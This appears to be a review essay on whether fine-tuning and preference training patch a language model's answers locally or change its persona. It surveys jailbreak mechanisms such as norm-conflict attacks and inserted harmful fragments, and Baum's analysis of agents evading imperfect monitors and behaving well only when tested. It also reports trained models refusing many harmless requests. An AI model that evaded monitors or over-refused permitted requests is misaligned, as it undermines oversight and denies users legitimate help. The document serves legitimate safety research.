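# Does Fine-Tuning Patch a Language Model's Answers or Change Its Persona?

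## What does fine-tuning change, and what would it mean for the change to stay local?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, declines certain requests and keeps to a certain tone. People also type prompts outside the set, so the model's behavior depends a great deal on how fine-tuning affects its answers to those prompts. Researchers disagree about this. Some think fine-tuning repairs the answers to prompts like those in the set and leaves the rest much as it was. Others think it can change something more general, which many researchers describe as the model's character, or persona.

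### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that large models have billions of. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model gives high probability to the actual next token across a huge body of web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

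That objective doesn't reward usefulness. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, gives the example of the original GPT-3, which often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Given the title of a bomb-making manual, such a model is also liable to continue with the text of the manual.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps the pretraining objective but changes the training text. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers, often written by people, and learns to imitate the answers. In its usual form, SFT gives no signal about bad answers.

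Preference training, which is fine-tuning towards answers that people or an AI judge prefer, supplies that signal. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out how it works. Developers assemble a sample of prompts, and the model writes several answers to each. Human raters compare the answers. A ranking of N answers yields N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is one reason for asking people to rank and not to grade. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score R, such that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

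P(raters prefer answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is only an estimate, and an algorithm that maximises it hard enough will end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the model as SFT left it. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version that Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the N training prompts, of the expected reward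 minus the weighted penalty. If training reached the optimum for a given prompt, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

(old probability) × e^(R/β)

where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 1, a two-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 7.4. With β at 2 the factor is 2.7. Chaudhari and colleagues point out the trade-off: a heavy penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it also holds the new model close to the old one, faults included.

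Developers still follow this order. Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large, diverse datasets and then put it through substantial "post-training", the term for everything that comes after pretraining.

### Prompts outside the sample

Chaudhari and colleagues give the LLaMA model's vocabulary as 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^45 strings of ten tokens. Most of these strings are gibberish, but human feedback covers only a tiny share of the sensible prompts too. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that many different reward functions fit the collected feedback perfectly and differ everywhere else.

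The same difficulty arises with the language model. The objective above averages only over the training prompts, so two models that answer those prompts identically get the same score, even if they answer other prompts differently. How a fine-tuned model answers other prompts depends on the network and on how the algorithm changes it.

Researchers call an input out of distribution (OOD) when it differs in kind from the training inputs, and in the sense used here, being new is not enough. If the training prompts are short English questions about cooking and health, another short English question about cooking is new but in distribution. A question in Swahili, a faulty Python file and the two-hundredth turn of a conversation are all out of distribution, though probably to different degrees. Researchers must choose how to measure that difference, and human judgments of similarity may not match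 how similar the inputs are in the network's internal processing.

The two views predict different results when a model's answers to a wide range of prompts are compared before and after fine-tuning. If the local-patching view is right, the differences shrink as the prompts become less like the trained ones, and eventually vanish. Millière holds a view of this kind about safety training, which he says steers models towards safe responses to specific prompts without giving them a general-purpose mechanism. If the persona view is right, answers to unrelated prompts also change, and the changes fit together as one character's behavior would. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) examines this case.

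A change in a fine-tuned model's answers to prompts unrelated to its new training isn't necessarily evidence for a persona. For example, fine-tuned models sometimes lose skills that the new training didn't cover, such as basic arithmetic, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

### Why a repair cannot stay on one prompt

The most extreme form of local patching would fix the answer to one prompt and have no effect anywhere else. A lookup table with one row per prompt would allow this, because changing one row leaves the others as they were. The formula for the optimum also treats each prompt separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so adjusting them for one prompt also changes the computation for other prompts.

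A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Describe each prompt by a list of features x, and let the model compute a score w · x, where w is a list of weights. The score might stand for how strongly the model leans towards a polite answer. A gradient step on prompt x adds a multiple of that prompt's own features to the weights, so w becomes w + cx, where c depends on the learning rate and the size of the error. The score of the trained prompt then moves by c(x · x). The score of any other prompt x' moves by c(x · x'), and the second prompt's share of the movement is

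(x · x') / (x · x)

A simple example has three features: topic A, topic B, and the assistant manner, which is whatever a prompt shares with all other requests to the assistant. The trained prompt is about topic A, so x = (1, 0, 1). An unrelated prompt is about topic B, so x' = (0, 1, 1). Their overlap x · x' is 1, and x · x is 2, so the unrelated prompt moves half as far as the trained one, although the training set contained nothing about topic B. If the shared feature is only 0.1 in both prompts, the overlap is 0.01 and x · x is 1.01, so the unrelated prompt moves about 1% as far. In general, when the shared feature has strength s, the unrelated prompt moves s²/(1 + s²) times as far as the trained one, which is 20% at s = 0.5 and 90% at s = 3.

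How far the change spreads also depends on how many topics the training set covers. If we train on prompts about n topics, all with the shared feature at 1, until every trained score has risen by 1, the score of a prompt on a topic outside the set rises by n/(n + 1). That is half for one topic and ten elevenths for ten. The rise is larger with more topics because every training prompt raises the shared weight, while only one raises each topic weight.

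Adding the topic B prompt to the training set, with its old score as the target, protects that prompt but not prompts on other topics. Gradient descent changes the weight for topic A by 2/3, the weight for topic B by −1/3 and the weight for the assistant manner by 1/3. The topic A prompt's score therefore rises by 1 and the topic B prompt's score does not change, but the score of a prompt on a third topic still rises by 1/3.

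Fine-tuning on one prompt therefore also changes the model's response to any other prompt whose representation overlaps with it. This is compatible with any reasonable version of the local patching view, because a 1% change on another prompt is local for most practical purposes. The two sides disagree about how much the network's representations of different prompts overlap.

### From the linear model to a large network

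A large network is not linear, but the effect of one small training step on it nearly is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single examples influence one another, derives the change in the log-probabilities at x' after one step on a prompt x with answer y:

change at x' ≈ −η · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the target answer. If the model already gives the target, training on it barely changes the output at other prompts. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, replaces the overlap x · x' and compares how the outputs at the two prompts respond to each parameter. A corrects for what the model already predicts at x'. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same equation to estimate the influence of one prompt on another,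 but only for the first token of the answer, because whole sequences are harder to handle.

The thesis first applies the equation to images of handwritten digits. After one training step on a "4", the network became more likely to classify a "9" as a "4", while its predictions for a "0" hardly changed. The overlap between digits inside the network roughly matched how similar they look to people.

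The thesis also reports SFT on 5,000 examples using language models with up to about three billion parameters, tracking 500 of the examples during training. Given question A, the preferred answer to a different question B became steadily more probable, though more slowly than the preferred answer to A. Ungrammatical strings became less probable, so training did not simply make all text more likely. Training on one answer seems to have made similar answers more probable too. But both questions came from the training set, so the experiment shows leakage between trained examples and doesn't test new prompts.

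For reinforcement learning, Tomihari splits K into two parts, one of which is an inner product of features, as in the linear model. Tomihari also measured how closely those features align across different texts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The mean was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, so real texts align more closely than the two toy prompts in the first worked example, which score 0.5. When features align this closely, the inner-product part of the update favours the same token in every context, which is too crude an effect to count as a shared persona. Finer distinctions between prompts come from the other part of K, which depends on the gradients of the features.

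This first-order picture fits some full training runs better than others. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often holds when the prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, stress that it does not always hold. They add a penalty on how far the parameters move and prove a bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation, though the bound loosens as training goes on. The usual penalty in RLHF constrains outputs on the training prompts, not the parameters, so this guarantee does not automatically carry over. The features can also change over thousands of steps, so two prompts that shared little at the start may share more at the end. The equation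 therefore explains why a training step affects other prompts, but how far the effect reaches in a large model has to be measured by experiment.

### Breadth, depth and robustness

Arguments about patching often confuse three questions that need separate evidence. Breadth is how many kinds of prompt get different answers after fine-tuning, and the discussion so far has all been about breadth. Depth is whether training removed the old behaviour or only hid it. Robustness is whether the new behaviour survives new formats, hostile prompts and further training.

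*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examines how deeply fine-tuning changes a model, using artificial tasks chosen so that the researchers could inspect the network's workings directly. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few gradient steps on a task that needed the old capability brought it back. The evidence comes mostly from small, controlled settings, with some support from models trained on simple stories.

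Depth can also refer to position within an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training in models of the time mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, enough to start a refusal. Getting a model without safety training to open with a stock refusal phrase made it look about as safe in tests as a trained one. When something triggered a different opening, the protection quickly failed.

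That habit of refusing could still be very broad, since the model can begin its reply with the same words after a dangerous request on any subject and in any language. Conversely, a developer might erase only a single fact, but so thoroughly that later training does not easily restore it.

Robustness depends on the kind of pressure. A broad change is more likely to survive a new format, because a new format is one more kind of prompt. Hostile prompts are a harder test, because an attacker searches for exceptions. If a safe behaviour fails on one variant in a thousand, an attacker who tries a thousand independent variants has a 63% chance of finding a failure, though an ordinary user may never see one. The wrapper experiments suggest that further training mainly tests the depth of the change.

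Evidence about one of these questions can therefore mislead us about another. A successful attack shows that the change is not fully robust, but it does not by itself show that training changed the model's behavior only on prompts resembling the sample. A trait that appears on unrelated prompts has spread widely, but a little more fine-tuning may still remove it.

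## Why do some researchers say preference training only patches answers?

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a detailed case for the patching view. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests do refuse when asked plainly, but determined users still get dangerous answers out of them. Millière thinks this happens because preference training gives a model habits but no way to work out which to follow when two conflict.

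Some of his premises concern the depth of the change and others its breadth. The evidence on depth is a good deal better.

### Millière's argument

Millière thinks that a model that has learned to refuse can still do everything it refuses to do, and that preference training only makes those capacities harder to reach with ordinary prompts. He cites the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and the "wrapper" experiments on small artificial tasks. He adds that preference training makes a model's answers less varied, and that a little further fine-tuning can bring harmful behaviour back.

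The patching view takes its name from Millière's next premise, that preference training "patches unwanted behavior for narrow distributions of problematic prompts". He grants that a model trained to refuse a simple question about building a bomb will typically refuse a similar question about building a missile. But he thinks the training carries over only to patterns like those in the training set, so developers have to find each new kind of attack, train against it and wait for the next one. Some once-famous attacks no longer work on ChatGPT, but he thinks the fixes treat the symptoms.

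Millière considers attacks that exploit conflicts between a model's norms the most effective and the hardest to fix, because they use what the model learned in training to defeat the purpose of that training. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and any two of these norms can conflict. A helpful answer may enable harm, an honest one may reveal something dangerous, and a model that tries too hard to please its user may stop telling the truth. An attacker can therefore set up a situation in which refusing seems unhelpful or the norm against harm seems not to apply. Attackers can also disguise a request or ask the model to play a role.

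Millière argues that a failure to recognize implausible stories doesn't explain why these attacks work. Many successful attacks use plausible stories, and the conflict between norms would be just as real if those stories were true. When researchers ask a model directly whether one of the far-fetched stories makes sense, it can readily identify the story as implausible, so it has the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't determine its behavior.

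Millière's last premise is that people handle conflicting norms better than language models do because people can deliberate. He borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which counts for something but can give way, and what a person should do all things considered. A promise creates a *prima facie* duty, but if keeping it means failing to prevent a serious accident, a sensible person weighs the two and concludes that preventing the accident comes first. Psychologists who hold dual-process theories similarly think that slow reflection monitors quick intuitive responses and sometimes overrides them. On Millière's account, preference training supplies only the quick responses. When a prompt activates two of them, its wording determines which is stronger, and the stronger one produces the answer.

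The comparison with people is the least tested part of the argument. Millière cites much research in which people fail to deliberate, especially under time pressure, mental load or distress, and fraudsters exploit such failures. He replies that people have the capacity to deliberate but sometimes fail to use it, and that highly trained officials resist manipulation remarkably well. He may be right, but his reply rests on the psychology of moral judgment and of fraud, not on a trial in which people and models faced the same attacks. An attacker can also try thousands of variants on a model that has no memory of the earlier attempts. Few human employees face that, so we don't know how well deliberation would protect them.

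### Do reasoning models deliberate?

If deliberation is what's missing, models that reason in writing before they answer might provide it. Companies began releasing such models in late 2024, and Millière examined two of them, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

He sets four requirements for genuine deliberation about norms. A model must reliably detect conflicts between norms, even in situations unlike any it has encountered. It must judge how much each norm matters in the case, given how immediate, severe and widespread the consequences are. It must resolve the conflict by explicitly weighing these considerations. Finally, its conduct must match its conclusion.

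Millière judges that both o1 and R1 fell short. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attacks on refusal training, o1 did better than OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o against the most effective attacks, but still failed against 28% of them. On a public platform where volunteers compete to break models, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. In some of Millière's own trials, R1 wrote that it should check for a safety problem and then complied anyway. In others, it refused in its final answer after setting out the forbidden material in its reasoning. Because R1 was then among the best models at general reasoning, he concludes that skill in mathematics and programming does not bring normative deliberation with it.

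The R1 trials are individual examples, so they don't measure how often such failures occur. They do show that the fourth requirement can fail on its own, since the model sometimes identified the problem correctly and then acted as if it hadn't. Both models are also old now. By October 2026, *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could describe aligned models as substantially robust to single-message attacks, whether written by people or optimised by an algorithm. Attacks that spread a request over several messages still succeed far more often.

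Both sides can use this history. A supporter of Millière will say that attackers switched to new methods and developers followed, as he predicted. But a collection of narrow patches should not have made models robust to single-message attacks in general, including ones written after the training. Together, successive rounds of training seem to have had a broader effect than blocking the individual attacks they targeted.

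Millière criticizes fine-tuning that rewards answers without teaching the reasons for them, not all fine-tuning. He was more hopeful about OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety rules.

This also makes the premise about leftover capacities less important than it looks. Some researchers want to make models safe by erasing dangerous knowledge, but Millière argues against relying on this. A model needs to know some chemistry to recognise that a request is dangerous, and the same knowledge has many harmless uses. He would therefore not object if a model that met all four of his requirements still had its dangerous capacities. His conclusion depends on the claims about breadth and deliberation.

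### How deep does the change go?

The best-known measurement of depth comes from Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with the base models from which developers had made them, one token at a time. Both models receive the same dangerous request x and the same opening of a harmful answer, y₁ to yₖ₋₁. Each then gives a probability to every possible next token v, and the researchers calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

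D(k) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v) × ln( P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) )

Because both models continue from the same text, D(k) isolates how differently they would go on from that exact point.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model has only two possible continuations, refusing and complying. At the first position, the aligned model assigns them 95% and 5%, and the base model assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 2.0. Now suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model assigns them 60% and 40%, and the base model 55% and 45%. The divergence is then about 0.005, roughly 400 times smaller. Qi and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

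Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation for why training stops there even though the training examples contain whole refusals. It starts from autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it is already going. In its strict form, this means that for any small number ε, there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. A base model that has seen the beginning of a refusal can therefore already finish it.

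The rest follows from how a network produces probabilities. It first computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each token, and then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A small change in a token's own logit changes its probability p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small change in another token's logit changes it at the rate −p × q, where q is the other token's probability. If one token has nearly all the probability, every one of these products is close to zero. Lyu and colleagues show that the squares of all the rates together sum to less than 2ε. If we also assume that the parameters can change the logits only at some limited rate C, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at the start of training must be smaller than

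C × √(2ε)

They then show that the late tokens contribute little to the training signal in both SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

For SFT, the effect is easy to see without the theorem. The push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This is the gap between target and prediction in the update equation for a single training step. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95, but if it gives the twentieth word 99%, the push is only 0.01. Training therefore mainly changes the opening of a refusal, because the base model already predicts most of the rest well.

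Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words would do equally well, and they treat the result as support for a softer version of the assumption.

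The softer version makes the theorem much weaker. With a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5, and the bound becomes C × 1, which holds for any set of probabilities. The push on the correct token is 0.5, about half of its maximum. An average can combine many tokens near 1 with a few that are hard to predict, and the argument works as stated for the tokens near 1. I expect the argument to explain why training changes the opening more than the rest, but not the full sharpness of the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured.

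Lyu and colleagues also show that the pattern depends on the training data. Ordinary safety data contains refusals with no harmful text in them, so the model isn't trained to recover once an answer turns harmful. An attacker can exploit this at any point by inserting a short harmful fragment, even well inside a refusal, to change the rest of the answer. When Lyu and colleagues trained models to return to the refusal after such fragments, the models resisted these attacks better and stayed competitive against several others. Preference training and SFT can evidently affect later parts of an answer if the examples require it.

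Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach. They accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the answer, and they choose what that stretch contains. Their model first assesses what the user is trying to do, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and only then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision on the last message of a conversation matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless.

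Ma and colleagues measured the token-by-token divergence between the model before and after this training, with both versions using the three-step format. The divergence was no longer concentrated in the first few tokens, but spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training therefore changed a later and longer stretch of the output, though the reply still depends heavily on a few tokens. When they forced the model to write a decision to refuse, the reply was safe in every case, even before training.

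The table gives their results for two small models. The figures for safe answers are means over five sets of attacks spread across several messages. XSTest and XSB measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

| Model | Stage | Safe answers | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | Three-step format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
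| | After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | Three-step format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | After training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

This somewhat resembles the deliberation Millière wanted, and it does well on his requirement that conduct agree with the conclusion. It does worse at weighing the case, since both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision step, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. Removing the assessment did much less damage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from committing to a decision early rather than from thinking the case over.

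The "wrapper" experiments by Jain and colleagues concern another kind of depth: old skills survive beneath the new behaviour. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about full-sized models, that they learn nearly all of their knowledge and skills in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them which format and style to use with people.

None of this implies that the change is narrow, and the wrapper finding could even support the persona view. If a model has learned from its pretraining text how a wide range of characters behave, a small adjustment might be enough to select one of them, which would affect its answers on every topic.

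It is also unclear how far the findings on depth apply beyond the models studied. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations. They treat it as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not as a settled explanation.

### How far does the change spread?

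Millière relies mainly on the success of attacks to argue that preference training has narrow effects, but his explanation of those attacks fits poorly with that view. An attack that exploits a conflict between norms works because the model's trained helpfulness outweighs its trained harmlessness. The attacker's scenario is unfamiliar, so helpfulness must have generalized beyond the training prompts. Millière accepts something like this when he describes SFT on requests and answers as teaching a general habit of following instructions. So on his own account, at least one trained disposition generalizes widely, and harmlessness either generalizes less or generalizes just as far but is outweighed.

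It is hard to tell these apart from the answers alone, because a model either refuses or complies, while spread comes in degrees. Suppose a prompt activates refusal with strength r and helpfulness with strength h, and the model refuses with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r − h))

Suppose r is 6 and h is 2 on a familiar dangerous request, so the model refuses 98% of the time. On an unfamiliar request, suppose r falls to 3 and the attacker's framing raises h to 5, so the model refuses 12% of the time. Half the strength of the refusal training has carried over to the new prompt, which is more than we would expect from a patch, but someone who saw only the answers would think that almost none of it had.

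Ma and colleagues ran a better test of breadth by training a Llama model against some attacks and measuring its safety against others. They built their harmful training conversations from one collection of dangerous requests and five families of attack. After training, the model gave safe answers to 99.5% of attacks built on a different collection, up from 62.5%. On three other test sets not used in training, its score rose from 59.8% to 96.6%, from 84.9% to 98.4% and from 38.0% to 58.5%. The training improved safety beyond its own examples and beyond close variants of them, such as requests about missiles instead of bombs.

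The lowest final score, 58.5%, is for attacks written by people. This gives Millière some support, since human attackers are good at finding situations that a training set leaves out. The tests also replayed fixed attacks, and Ma and colleagues leave open how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The extra refusals of harmless requests suggest another limit. XSTest consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the model may have learned in part to react to how a request sounds. If so, the change carries over to prompts that sound similar, including harmless ones that the model should answer.

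Millière expected a similar weakness in methods that act on a network's internal representations instead of its answers. He argues that they too depend on how harmful content looks in the training examples, and that they make models refuse too much. Ma and colleagues tested one such method, X-Boundary, on the same data, and the results were close to what he predicted. On the Llama model, X-Boundary raised safety to 97.9% against attacks built on the training collection but only to 52.0% against attacks written by people, and refusals on XSB rose from 30.0% to 50.3%.

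### Which feature of the examples does a model pick up?

Preference training can also fail to generalize as intended because the model learns the wrong feature of the data. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. It gives a model a series of choices by one user in which a moral value always goes together with a writing style. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the fair one writes formally.

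The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value. Guessing would score 0.5. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the style. This is consistent with Millière's view that written reasoning does not by itself make a model attend to the right considerations.

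In the benchmark's "training phase", the models learned the preferences from examples in the prompt. Their parameters never changed, so the figure of 0.30 does not measure the effect of preference training. Ashkinaze and colleagues regard the results as a sign of biases from the models' earlier training, and they leave fine-tuning to future work.

It is also hard to say what a good score would be. The examples fit both rules equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the choice matching the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When they tested their materials on people, the participants predicted the intended option in 91% of cases, but they had been told which value the user held, while the models had to infer it.

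Even if fine-tuning gave the same result, it would not support the view that training only patches individual answers. A model that learned from such data to prefer formal language might prefer it on every subject, and that would be a broad change based on the wrong feature. The benchmark weakens the assumption that whatever spreads is the value the raters had in mind.

### When training changes only what the penalty can reach

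Training could also remove the visible sign of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and someone who checked only the written reasoning could not tell which had happened.

Developers know of this risk. According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read the model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misconduct.

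Training that merely stopped a model from mentioning its shortcuts would be a patch in a fairly literal sense, but not quite the kind Millière describes, which covers some prompts and misses others. What the model writes would not match what it does, and the habit of not mentioning shortcuts could spread to many tasks.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might produce gaps of this sort. Consider an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains g, the penalty is L and the monitor catches a share q of violations, then breaking the rule pays on average whenever

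g > q × L

With a gain of 10 points, a penalty of 50 and a monitor that catches one violation in ten, the agent gains 5 points per violation on average. If the monitor catches one in four, the agent loses 2.5 points per violation on average. But further training can also teach the agent to avoid detection. If the monitor then catches only one in ten again, the agent would again gain from violations, and the extra training would have made it less safe.

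Baum argues that separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. The agent might explain a safety rule correctly when asked, yet ignore it in the middle of a task. This is an analysis of what the reward favours, not of what any particular model has learned.

Baum's argument also suggests that good behaviour fails when the agent can tell that the penalty no longer applies, whereas in Millière's account it fails as prompts become less like the training examples. If Baum is right, an agent could behave well on a request that looks like a safety test and badly on one that looks like ordinary work, even if both cover the same subject in nearly the same words.

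## Does preference training carry over to new inputs better than imitation?

Because RLHF usually starts from an SFT model, comparing the model before and after RLHF shows what preference training added. The local-patching view predicts that the effect of preference training fades on unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Almost all earlier work had measured RLHF models only on the kind of prompt they were trained on.

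### A higher score or a smaller drop

Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and tested the result on news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on two unfamiliar sets of instructions. One was AlpacaEval, a mixture of instructions from other collections. The other was harder, and each of its prompts contained several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 chose between the model's answer and a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

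They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen answers and the reward model picks one. This doesn't train the language model any further, so it helps separate the benefit of having a reward model from the benefit of training against it.

"Generalises better" can mean either a higher score on new prompts or a smaller generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar prompts minus the score on new ones. For example, if one model fell from 60% to 45% and another from 40% to 30%, the second would have the smaller gap, but the first would still be better on new prompts. The reference answers also differ between test sets, so part of a drop may occur only because the new references were harder to beat.

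RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, familiar or not, but its score didn't always drop less on unfamiliar inputs. All three methods dropped by similar amounts on news articles in the summarisation task and on AlpacaEval, while RLHF dropped much less than SFT on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly, without a reference answer. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar prompts.

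The gains from preference training did not shrink on these new inputs, and sometimes they grew. That counts against a strict version of the patching view, but the new inputs were still similar to the training data. A request to summarise a news article is still a request for a summary, in English, from someone who isn't trying to trick the model. The score measures which answer GPT-4 prefers, so a model could improve on all of these tests and still be just as easy to talk into giving dangerous advice.

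The best-of-16 results suggest that the losses in summarisation came from the model writing the summaries rather than the reward model judging them. The reward model agreed with human judges on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. Kirk and colleagues regard this as almost no real loss, since people also agree with one another less about news summaries. Yet best-of-16 had the same gap as plain SFT.

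RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 posts, and on two of their three measures the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 also used a reward model but did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect. A heavier KL penalty did not restore the variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

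A tendency towards one style regardless of the input is a broad but shallow change, so it is hard to describe as a set of fixes to particular answers.

### Does imitation only memorise?

The dispute then moved from human preferences to tasks with correct answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

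Chu and colleagues first trained the model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps under the new rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. In the text version of the card game, success rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. RL also improved performance in the versions with images, while SFT reduced it.

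Most of these differences come from SFT lowering performance rather than RL raising it. In the card game, RL finished 11.6 points ahead, and 8.1 of those points were SFT's loss. RL's gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. Performance on the new rule improved by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by about half a point with one. RL also needed some SFT first, because the untuned model rambled too much to earn any reward. But when Chu and colleagues started RL from a model with far too much SFT, RL could not recover the lost performance.

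Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban training prompts, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test prompts they had other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT, the model almost never solved puzzles with the renamed moves.

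Lin and colleagues suspected that the model could still solve the renamed puzzles but was no longer using the instructions. They built a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. The model, which had scored 0% on the renamed puzzles, scored 93% on this test, so it was solving the puzzles but answering in the old words despite the prompt.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues varied the prompts. For each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and defined each word in the prompt. Separately, they tried training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban.

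| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
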